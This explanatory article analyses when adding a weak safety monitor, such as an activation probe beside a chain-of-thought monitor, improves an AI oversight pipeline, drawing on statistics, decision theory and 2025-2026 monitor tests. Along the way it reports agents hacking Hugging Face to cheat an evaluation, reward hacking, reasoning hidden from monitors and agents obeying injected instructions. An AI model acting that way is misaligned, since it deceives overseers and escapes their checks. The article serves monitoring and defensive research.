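# When adding a weak safety monitor improves or degrades an AI oversight pipeline

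## How AI systems are monitored, and what it means for a monitor to help

In AI safety, a monitor is any automatic signal that scores an AI system's activity for signs of harm or misbehaviour. Developers usually run several at once, because each one misses some harm and flags some harmless work. A weak monitor beats chance, but at the alarm rate its operator can handle, it still misses many harmful cases or raises many false alarms. Adding one may catch harm that the existing monitors miss, but it may also overwhelm the people who check the alarms or give them a false sense of safety. Psychologists, doctors and courts have faced the same choice for decades when deciding whether to add another test or risk score.

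### The three signals

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It can browse the web, run code it has written, or split the work with other agents, so its mistakes have consequences outside the chat. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation, according to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a post from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. The agents had left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI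 models to analyze the evidence. No team of people can read that much while the agents are still working, so software reads the transcripts first.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In practice, this evidence comes from the model's reasoning, internal activity and behaviour.

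Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), and a CoT monitor is a language model that reads it and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect the text to be revealing. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory, because its computation runs through a fixed stack of layers and a late result can only get back to the early layers as written text. On easier tasks, a model could skip the writing but often reasons in text anyway. Models about to exploit a flaw have written "Let's hack". *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that CoT monitoring beats monitoring actions alone in practical settings. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties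 that make CoT monitoring work are weakening.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of its text. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token, and developers train the probe on them. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages the sums over all the tokens. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the main advantage is low cost. The model has already computed its activations, so the probe costs almost nothing to run, whereas a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. Google DeepMind now runs such probes on Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

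The same probe can be strong on some traffic and weak on other traffic. On their own, probes perform worse than classifiers built on language models, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), so developers often add one of those classifiers as a second stage after the probe. But the best probes from Kramár's team roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at spotting cyberattack requests. The same team found that older probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

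A behavioural check looks at what the system does: its tool calls, its outputs, or its answers to test cases that the developer has planted. A simple one checks whether an agent opened a file outside its own folder. Other checks happen before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, alongside monitoring during training and use. A fixed test gives evidence about a model's general habits, while a check on tool calls gives evidence about the task in progress. In practice, behavioural checks can overlap somewhat with checks on a model's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that developers now commonly have one language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

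### From score to action

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow database. The agent finds a password in a settings file and uses it to log in to an unrelated server. The probe's score rises as the agent plans the login. The CoT monitor reads the plan and gives it, say, 0.8 out of 1. A behavioural check records a login to a machine that is not on the approved list. A rule then combines the three results, for example by taking the highest score, taking a weighted average, or raising an alarm if any one signal is high enough. If the combined result passes a threshold, an alarm goes to a reviewer (a person or another model), who decides whether to dismiss the alarm, pause the agent or shut it down. The monitors, the rule, the threshold and the reviewer make up the pipeline.

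OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind that the company runs on its own models. Probes run on every token the model produces and pass possible trouble to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A later post, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), numbers the layers, with probes at layer 0, followed by a model-based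 reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The human response comes after these.

A monitor's position in such a stack matters a great deal. A false alarm from a layer-0 probe uses some computing time because a machine reads it next, but if the same probe paged a person directly, the false alarm would take up that person's attention.

### A running example

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 agent tasks, 100 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of tasks that are harmful) is 0.1%. A CoT monitor flags 70 of the 100 harmful tasks, so its detection rate (or true positive rate) is 70%. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless tasks, which is its false-alarm rate (or false positive rate). The developer also has a weak probe with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

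| | CoT monitor | Weak probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks caught, out of 100 | 70 | 40 |
| False alarms | 999 | 2,997 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 6.5% | about 1.3% |
| False alarms per catch | about 14 | about 75 |

The CoT monitor flags 70% of harmful tasks and only 1% of harmless ones, but about 14 in every 15 of its alarms are false because harmless tasks outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If 10% of tasks were harmful, the same monitor would raise 7,000 true alarms and 900 false ones per 100,000 tasks, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be real.

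Most monitors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. The alarm budget, which is the highest false-alarm rate or number of alarms the operator can handle, limits how low the threshold can go.

Researchers often summarise a monitor over every possible threshold at once with a figure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

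AUROC = P(harmful case scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. If the two monitors in the example gave only yes-or-no answers, the CoT monitor would have an AUROC of about 0.85 and the probe about 0.69. Neither number depends on the base rate or the alarm budget. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, objects that AUROC averages over many thresholds that no operator would use.

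A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check and ten independent chances to fire during a harmless task. It will raise at least one alarm on about 40% of such tasks. A developer who looks only at the per-check rate will therefore underestimate how many tasks are affected. The rates in the running example are per task.

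The table doesn't give the developer enough information to decide whether to add the probe. The CoT monitor catches 70 harmful tasks and misses 30. The probe catches 40, which could include all of the missed 30 or none of them.

### Two starting positions

Some argue for adding the weak monitor because every known safety method sometimes fails, and stacking several lets one catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in stacked slices rarely line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours layers over the search for one extremely dependable technique, because no single technique guarantees enough safety. On this view, a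 40% detection rate is acceptable for the probe, which only has to catch some of what the existing CoT monitor misses.

If two monitors miss independently, the chance that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Here that is 0.3 × 0.6, which would leave about 18 harmful tasks unflagged instead of 30. This estimate depends on the misses being independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and adds that the calculation needs correcting wherever the layers fail together.

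The other camp starts with the people who have to review the alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, reviewing the CoT monitor's alarms takes about 180 hours, and the probe's false alarms alone would add up to 500 more. Even very capable monitors have this problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on a study of AI models reading agent logs, says that the auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without doing it as intended) but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio is far better than either monitor's in the running example, but OpenTools still expected it to overwhelm human reviewers at scale.

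A monitor can also make people complacent. Korbak and colleagues, who support CoT monitoring, warn against "a false sense of safety", because a model may do its harmful reasoning in its activations and leave the text looking clean. A weak monitor makes this worse, since the absence of a flag is little evidence that a task is safe. In the running example, a task picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A pass from the probe lowers that chance only to about 1 in 1,600, so it is a mistake to treat the pass as clearance.

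### Three meanings of "help"

The two camps partly talk past each other, because they have different things in mind when they say that a monitor helps.

A monitor can help by adding new information, meaning that its signal helps predict which tasks are harmful beyond what the existing monitors provide. Gao points out that a model's activations follow entirely from its inputs, so a reader with unlimited ability and access to all those inputs would learn nothing more from a probe. Real monitors fall well short of that. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which CoT monitoring can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may be clear but the monitor misjudges it. A probe could add something in any of these cases. For an operator's purposes, a second monitor adds information if it recovers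 what the first one missed, even if that information was already in the text.

A monitor can also help by improving decisions, so that the pipeline catches more harm within the same alarm budget, or the same harm with fewer alarms. New information doesn't guarantee this. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads, to see whether it could predict when the agent would carry them out. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as having too few, so the result isn't a reliable estimate of the probe's true detection rate. It does show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold where it is used. Conversely, Korbak and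 colleagues give an example in which a monitor with many false alarms can still be worth using because responding to an alarm takes little effort, for instance when the system can have the model try again.

Finally, helping can mean that fewer harms occur. This requires the alarm to come in time, the reviewer to believe it, and the response to do more good than damage. Gao cites earlier work on a critic, a model that judges another model's steps, which had an AUROC of 0.94 but could still lower the success rate when the system acted on its verdicts. Gao therefore treats the benefit of intervening as a separate question that alarm accuracy alone cannot settle.

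The weak probe could pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. If 12 of its 40 catches are tasks that the CoT monitor missed, it adds new information, and defenders of layered monitoring are right about that. But if the developer can review only 1,100 alarms, the CoT monitor's alarms already take up 1,069 of those reviews, and most of the probe's alarms can be reviewed only by replacing alarms that are five times as likely to be real. Even if the developer pays to review them all, the 12 extra catches prevent nothing if the reviewer, after some 2,000 false alarms, approves those tasks anyway.

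## How to measure what a second signal adds to the first

In the 1950s, psychologists working on hiring tests began to argue that a new test should predict outcomes better than the best methods employers already had. Lee Sechrest set out this idea in 1963 as incremental validity, which is how much a measure improves prediction beyond the measures already in use.

### Beating what is already known

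Sechrest's standard requires a test to do more than beat chance. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) recounts that he wanted a test to improve at least on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and thought it should also improve on simpler and cheaper tests. For the weak probe in the running example, this means comparing it with the CoT monitor and with facts the developer can easily get, such as which tools the agent can use and how long the task has run. A probe that had only learned to flag long tasks might beat chance without improving on those facts.

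For two decades few psychologists ran the comparison. When Howard Garb reviewed the research in 1984, only 32 studies met his criteria, and many common tests had never been checked this way. Biographical data, neuropsychological tests, and the MMPI (a long personality questionnaire) added validity for some predictions about adults. Results were inconsistent for the Rorschach inkblots, for tests in which people make up stories about pictures, and for tests in which they finish incomplete sentences. Adding the videotape of an interview to its transcript brought no improvement, even though a videotape contains information that a transcript leaves out. Adding a probe to a text monitor may likewise bring no improvement, even if the probe picks up information that the text leaves out.

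Some second measures noticeably improve prediction. Hunsley and Meyer cite a 1998 review of hiring methods by Schmidt and Hunter, in which tests of general mental ability correlated .51 with job performance. (A correlation runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) Adding work samples, in which applicants do part of the actual job, raised the correlation to .63.

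### The semipartial correlation

The usual way to put a number on the increment is the semipartial correlation. Let Y be harm, A the new signal (here the probe) and B the existing one (the CoT monitor). Then:

increment from A = (r_YA − r_YB × r_AB) / √(1 − r_AB²)

Here r_YA is the probe's correlation with harm, r_YB is the CoT monitor's correlation with harm, and r_AB is the correlation between the two monitors. The numerator is the probe's correlation with harm minus the correlation it would have just from tracking the CoT monitor, which also tracks harm. The denominator rescales the result to the part of the probe's scores that the CoT monitor doesn't predict.

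Suppose that on some test set the probe correlates .30 with harm and the CoT monitor .50. What the probe adds then depends entirely on how closely the two monitors agree:

| Correlation between the monitors | Increment from the probe | Best combined correlation with harm |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .25 | .56 |
| .60 | 0 | .50 |
| .80 | −.17 | .53 |

On its own, the probe has a correlation of .30 with harm in all three rows. In the first row, removing its overlap with the CoT monitor leaves a correlation of (.30 − .05) / .995, or about .25. In the second, .50 × .60 is exactly .30, so the probe's whole correlation with harm comes from that overlap.

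In the third row, the increment is negative, but the combined correlation still goes up because the best formula subtracts part of the probe's score. It gives the CoT monitor a weight of about .72 and the probe a weight of about −.28. Subtraction can help when the monitors share an error. If both scores rise whenever a task mentions passwords, for example, a high probe score next to a high CoT score suggests that the topic raised both, and subtracting some of the probe's score removes part of the error. But few operators would think to use a harm detector as evidence of safety, and averaging the two scores in this row would lower the correlation with harm from .50 to .42. A negative weight is also fragile because it depends on the shared error staying the same.

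The formula's result depends on which monitor is entered first. When the two correlate at .60, the probe adds nothing to the CoT monitor, but the CoT monitor adds .40 to the probe. Hunsley and Meyer explain that the first measure entered is credited with everything the two share, so entering the existing measure first is a strict test of the new one. A probe's increment also has to be reported with the monitors it was added to, because a probe that is useless alongside a strong CoT monitor may be valuable alongside a weak one.

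A second signal also adds less when harm is rare. The textbook author Anne Anastasi warned that at very low base rates any valid test might add something, but the gain would probably be tiny. In the running example, where 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, the CoT monitor's alarms correlate only .21 with harm and the probe's only .07. If 10% of tasks were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give correlations of .77 and .44.

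When harms are rare, a tiny increase in correlation is a poor reason to reject a monitor. Suppose that 12 of the probe's 40 catches are new and that the two monitors' false alarms are unrelated. Adding the probe then raises the best combined correlation only from .21 to about .22, but the monitors together flag 82 harmful tasks instead of 70. They also raise nearly 3,000 more false alarms, and whether the 12 extra catches justify those depends on how much each catch is worth.

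### Why free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

Adding a monitor seems unable to make decisions worse, since the operator can always ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved this for an ideal decision-maker who gets the extra information for free. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had proved versions before him, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

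The proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the signal, the decision-maker picks the one action that is best on average. With it, they can pick a different action for each result e that the signal might give:

Σ_e max_a Σ_h P(h, e) u(a, h) ≥ max_a Σ_e Σ_h P(h, e) u(a, h)

Here h is the true state (harmful or harmless), a is an action, P(h, e) is the probability of state h and result e occurring together, and u(a, h) is how good action a is in state h. The left side is the expected value of choosing the best action separately for each result, and the right side is the expected value of the best single action for all results. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxes, where a government that picks the best tax regime for each state in the country does at least as well as one that imposes a single national regime. The two sides are equal only if some action is among the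 best for every result.

The running example can be worked through in the same way. With 12 new catches and unrelated false alarms, the 100,000 tasks fall into four groups:

| Alarm from | Tasks | Harmful | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 58 | 28 | 48% |
| CoT monitor only | 1,011 | 42 | 4.2% |
| Probe only | 2,979 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 95,952 | 18 | 0.02% |

Adding the probe never produces a net loss for an ideal operator, who reviews a group only when its expected catches are worth more than the reviews they require. If one catch is worth 500 reviews, any group with a catch rate above 0.2% is worth reviewing, so the operator adds the probe-only alarms and gains the equivalent of 3,021 reviews. If a catch is worth 100 reviews, the operator reviews the CoT monitor's alarms as before and ignores the rest, so the probe changes nothing. If a catch is worth only 20 reviews,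 the probe lets the operator skip the alarms that the CoT monitor raised alone, for a net gain equivalent to 171 reviews.

David Blackwell asked more generally when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible decision. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one experiment more informative than a second if every expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment's results by adding random noise to the first's. Two monitors together always meet this definition relative to either one alone, because the operator can ignore one score. When there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. The weak probe misses more harm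 than the CoT monitor and raises more false alarms, so an ideal operator would not replace the CoT monitor with the probe but would still add the probe if it were free.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow separate out:

- Looking is free, in money, time and missed opportunities.
- Looking doesn't change the events that decide how well each action turns out.
- The decision-maker updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the action with the highest expected value.
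- The possible observations are clear-cut, so that exactly one of them occurs and the observer knows which.

The first assumption fails in any pipeline where the operator can't ignore the probe. If every probe alarm goes into the review queue, reviewers have to open 2,979 extra cases. If a catch is worth 100 reviews, the probe's value then falls from zero to −1,779 reviews.

Free information can also do harm if getting or using it changes the outcomes. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could look up the novel's villain for free before deciding. Looking would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers not to know. A monitor can cause a similar problem if developers train a model against its scores and the model's behaviour shifts in response.

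The requirement that observations be clear-cut also matters. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd", and a bettor who looks will bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, the bettor will bet on odd and also lose. Philosophers dispute whether evidence really works like this. A monitor's numerical score doesn't have this problem, but a reviewer's vague impression of a long transcript might.

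For a developer, the most important qualification is that "never hurts" holds only *in expectation, given the decision-maker's own beliefs*. If the operator who values a catch at 500 reviews believes that the probe finds 12 new harmful tasks, but it really finds 3, reviewing its alarms loses the equivalent of 1,470 reviews. The operator applied the theorem correctly but overestimated how many new harmful tasks the probe finds.

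### The information ceiling

Good's theorem limits the loss from a second signal. For activation probes, there is also the limit on the gain mentioned earlier, which applies to an unlimited reader of the model's full input. With O for that input, including the model's own earlier output, and A for the activations, Gao writes the ceiling as:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because a reader with the full input and a copy of the model could compute the activations and apply the probe without access to the original run.

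This reader has to know the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows that, for a reader who knows the weights, the full set of activations contains exactly as much information about Y as the text does. If the reader doesn't know the weights, the activations can contain more, because they also carry traces of the weights. For instance, if extra training has given a model a hidden disposition, its activations might reveal this before the transcript does.

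More basically, real monitors can't extract everything from what they read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the classical sense, because someone with infinite computing power could have worked out the contents anyway, but it makes the message far more useful to everyone else. The paper therefore measures information by what a particular class of readers can do with it, so computation can create usable information. In a more ordinary example from *Data Checklist* (2024), a program learns more easily from embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, than from counts of short word sequences.

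Activations can help a monitor for the same reason. The monitored model has already done a lot of computation on the transcript, and a simple weighted sum of its activations may be able to pick up some of the results. A text monitor that uses little compute would have to derive those results from scratch.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, describe two ways a CoT monitor can fail. It can fail to follow the model's reasoning, which they call an information gap, or it can misjudge whether the output counts as misbehaviour, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the main problem with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If they are right, a better text monitor might provide much of what a probe adds today.

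A probe that beats one text monitor may well lose to another. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares probes on a model reading a story with predictors that see only the story's text. It treats a win for the probes as an advantage over those particular predictors and does not conclude that the text lacks the information. Such an advantage is still useful to an operator who can't afford a better text monitor.

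### When a second reading looks like a new signal

A second monitor can also appear to add to the first without detecting anything new. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) explains why with simulated data. Hot days bring more ice cream sales and more swimming pool deaths, so the two correlate at .49. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the correlation. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, leaves a correlation of .33, so ice cream sales seem to predict pool deaths even after accounting for heat. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

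Controlling for the noisy rating removes only part of temperature's influence, so ice cream sales, another noisy indicator of temperature, account for some of the rest. Similarly, a probe added to a noisy CoT monitor could improve prediction by providing a second noisy measurement of the same misbehaviour, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the probe detects a different kind.

Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often an analyst would make this mistake with a standard test that should be wrong 5% of the time. Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not random error. They gave the predictor and the control the same reliability:

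| Sample size | Underlying correlations | Error rate at reliability .4 | Error rate at reliability .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | .5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | .4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | .3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | .2 | 76% | 25% |

More data makes this error more likely, because the leftover correlation is real in the noisy measurements and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. In the table, the error rate climbs to 76% even though the underlying correlations get weaker. So even with 30,000 labelled transcripts, a statistically significant increment doesn't prove that a probe adds new information.

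The semipartial formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two monitors both measure how suspicious a transcript reads, and a perfect measure of that would correlate .50 with harm. If each monitor has a reliability of .8, each will correlate about .45 with harm, and they will correlate .80 with each other. The second monitor then adds a semipartial correlation of about .15. If the reliability of both drops to .4, it adds about .21. Hunsley and Meyer suggest .15 to .20 as a reasonable contribution for the third measure in a set, so a monitor that measures nothing new can produce an increment that would normally look respectable. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a reliability of .8 and only 300 cases, an analyst has a better than 65% chance of wrongly concluding that two measures of the same thing contribute separately.

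The duplicate makes a real contribution. If a CoT monitor gives the same transcript a score of .8 on one run and .4 on the next, averaging several runs will give a better score, which is useful to an operator who only wants better predictions. But the gain has a limit. In the example with a reliability of .8, a second reading raises the correlation with harm from .45 to .47, and further readings could not raise it above .50.

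A signal that covers a new kind of failure can go beyond that limit. If an agent logs in to an unrelated server and its reasoning never mentions the login, rereading the reasoning won't reveal it, but a check on its tool calls might. Agreement between similar monitors is therefore weak reassurance. Hunsley and Meyer write that when two sources of data are essentially the same, their agreement offers "little more than an unwarranted sense of security".

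A developer can roughly separate the gain from new information from the gain from averaging out noise. One way is to compare how much the probe adds with how much a second run of the CoT monitor would add, since a rerun can only average out noise. Another, suggested by Sechrest, is to correct the correlation between the two monitors for unreliability. Dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates how strongly they would correlate without random error. If two monitors correlate at .80 and each has a reliability of .8, the corrected correlation is 1.0, so they measure the same thing. If they correlate at .60, it is .75, so the second monitor may add new information.

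Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the measurement error into the analysis. They tried these on data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires with overlapping traits. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of the same trait seemed to predict many behaviours independently of each other. For extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, which are supposed to be the same in both questionnaires, the structural models removed almost all of these findings.

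Any such correction needs an estimate of reliability. Running a CoT monitor repeatedly on the same transcripts provides part of that estimate. A probe always gives the same score for the same activations, which can make it look perfectly reliable when it isn't. A developer could train several probes on different samples and measure how much their scores differ, or follow Westfall and Yarkoni's advice for measures with unknown reliability and check whether the conclusion holds across a range of assumed reliabilities.

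### Labels that favour one monitor

All of these calculations require knowing which tasks were really harmful. Somebody has to label the tasks, and how they do it can determine the result in advance. Psychologists call the classic form of this problem criterion contamination, which occurs when a test's results influence the outcome that researchers use to judge the test. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of an intelligence test checked against teachers' ratings of their pupils' intelligence. If the teachers have already seen the test scores, the test will look better than it is, and any rival measure will look worse.

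The same thing happens if investigators open only the CoT monitor's alarms and label every other task harmless. In the running example, they find 70 harmful tasks, so the CoT monitor appears to have caught all of them and the probe appears to have caught 28. The probe's 12 new catches count as false alarms, so it appears to add no catches, even though it caught 40% of the harmful tasks that the CoT monitor missed.

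Investigating the alarms from both monitors fixes that problem but still overstates the pipeline's detection rate. The investigators now find 82 harmful tasks, and the detection rate appears to be 100% because the count leaves out the 18 harmful tasks that neither monitor flagged. Finding those 18 by hand would be slow, since a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks would contain about 0.2 harmful ones on average. This is one reason to test monitors on planted cases, where the developer knows in advance which tasks are harmful.

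Labels can favour a monitor even if the labellers haven't seen its scores. Hunsley and Meyer describe a study that predicts teenagers' diagnoses from ratings by parents, teachers and the teenagers themselves. If the diagnoses come from interviews with the parents, the parents' ratings have an unfair advantage, because the same people supplied both and their blind spots affect both. Similarly, a language model that labels transcripts by reading them will tend to miss what a CoT monitor misses, and the agreement between them will look like accuracy. Checking that the labels are consistent won't reveal this bias, because a shared bias can produce consistent labels.

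Such labels put probes at a particular disadvantage. Denamganaï points out that if the transcript alone settles whether a label is true, a monitor that also reads activations can't show an advantage over an ideal transcript reader, even if activations would help with other questions. To test a question that the transcript doesn't settle, Denamganaï put a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question and asked whether the hint had caused the model's answer. The label comes from running the model again without the hint, so neither monitor has any part in producing it.

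Gao's AgentDojo test labels each case by whether the agent went on to carry out the attacker's instructions. These labels allow a fair comparison between a probe and a text monitor when both make their predictions before the agent acts. They would be poorly suited to judging a behavioural check that reads the same tool calls as the labeller, because the labels would depend partly on the check's own input.

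## What reasoning monitors, probes and behavioural checks have added to one another in tests

Most tests of AI monitors compare one monitor with another. An operator who can run both needs to know how much more the pair catches than either one alone, at an alarm rate reviewers can handle. A few tests from 2025 and 2026 measured something close to this, mostly by adding a probe to a monitor that reads text, and their results ranged from a large gain to none.

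### A probe added to a text monitor

Gao ran the most detailed comparison, on four prediction problems:

- whether an input is high-stakes, meaning that a mistake by the model could seriously harm the user
- whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before it has written anything
- whether an AgentDojo agent will carry out an attacker's hidden instructions
- whether a web agent will fail a task in customer-management software

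The high-stakes problem comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models and left combining the two to future work.

For each problem, Gao built a text monitor, a probe and a joint monitor that combined their scores. The text monitor could use only what an outside observer would see when the prediction was made. Gao set each monitor's threshold on a separate group of harmless cases so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of new harmless cases would raise an alarm. The table gives the detection rates at those thresholds.

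| Problem | Text monitor | Probe | Both | Change from adding the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 38% | 50% | 64% | +26 points |
| Refusal | 61% | 72% | 72% | +11 points |
| Injected instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% | −3 points |
| Failed web task | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | unknown |

The pair caught more than either monitor alone only on high-stakes inputs. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 15 to 43 points, but there are reasons to expect a smaller gain in practice. The text monitor was a simple classifier based on the words in the input, so a language model might have closed some of the gap. Gao also set each threshold at the highest score among only 69 harmless cases. A different 69 cases could have changed the thresholds and the gain, and the interval doesn't account for this because it keeps the thresholds fixed. At a 10% budget, the gain shrank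 to 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22.

On refusals, the text monitor was stronger because it also used three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Adding the probe raised detection by 11 points and cut the false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 2.4%. But the probe alone did just as well at that budget, catching 72% with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, so an operator could have used it in place of the text monitor. Some of the test requests had appeared in the training data, so Gao repeated the analysis on the 762 that hadn't. The gain in detection fell to 8 points, with an interval from 5 to 12.

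The 3-point loss on injected instructions comes from a single case. Of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker, the text monitor caught 2 and the joint monitor caught 1. This difference is too small to show that the probe did harm, but the results showed no benefit either. Adding the probe had already lowered the AUROC on the training data from .902 to .888. At a 10% budget, both monitors caught the same 22 cases.

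False alarms also exceeded the 10% budget. The text and joint monitors raised false alarms on 15 of 75 harmless cases (20%), and the probe on 14 (19%). Gao had set the thresholds on 100 other harmless cases. If the two groups had been alike, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising that many false alarms, so the groups must have differed. A developer who had hired reviewers for a 10% rate would have had about twice as many false alarms as expected. At the 5% budget, every catch came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 3% overall.

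In the web test, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds. The method needs at least 59 for a 5% false-alarm budget and 29 for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold and the monitors raised no alarms. The lack of false alarms is therefore not evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The AUROC rose from .85 to .87 when Gao added the probe, but the interval for that gain includes zero.

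The largest gain came where the text monitor was simplest, as expected if the probe partly compensates for weak text analysis. But Gao warns against ranking the four settings because they differ in what the monitors predict, which models are monitored and how cases are counted. Gao had also required a monitor to reach 80% detection at both budgets to count as useful, and no monitor met that requirement.

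### How a good ranking can catch nothing

Gao's probe that had an AUROC of .92 but detected nothing at the 5% budget was a secondary version that averaged activations over the whole request. Both results can hold because AUROC is calculated from every pair of harmful and harmless cases, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless cases.

Suppose a probe scores 100 harmless cases and some harmful ones. Eight of the harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92 score below all the harmful ones. A random harmful case then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is .92. But if the operator allows at most five false alarms, the threshold has to sit above every harmful case, and the probe catches none of them, although it would catch them all if eight false alarms were allowed.

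Gao's test also measured the AUROC on single attempts by the agent, but the detection rate on cases of ten attempts each. One harmless attempt with an unusually high score could set off an alarm for its whole case, so the threshold had to be higher than it would be for single attempts. Gao's rule set it at the second-highest score among 100 harmless cases. No case in the test, harmful or harmless, scored above it, so the probe never raised an alarm. At the 10% budget, the same probe caught 4 of the 38 harmful cases with no false alarms.

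*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, found a similar drop. A probe for falsified claims, with an AUROC of .979, caught 57% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 19% at 1%.

A monitor can also perform better at its chosen threshold while its AUROC gets worse. Gao retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from .934 to .918, but at a 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 78% to 81% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. In a version aimed at the 5% budget, detection fell from 72% to 57%. Developers therefore have to measure the change in performance at the budget they intend to use, because AUROC may move in the opposite direction.

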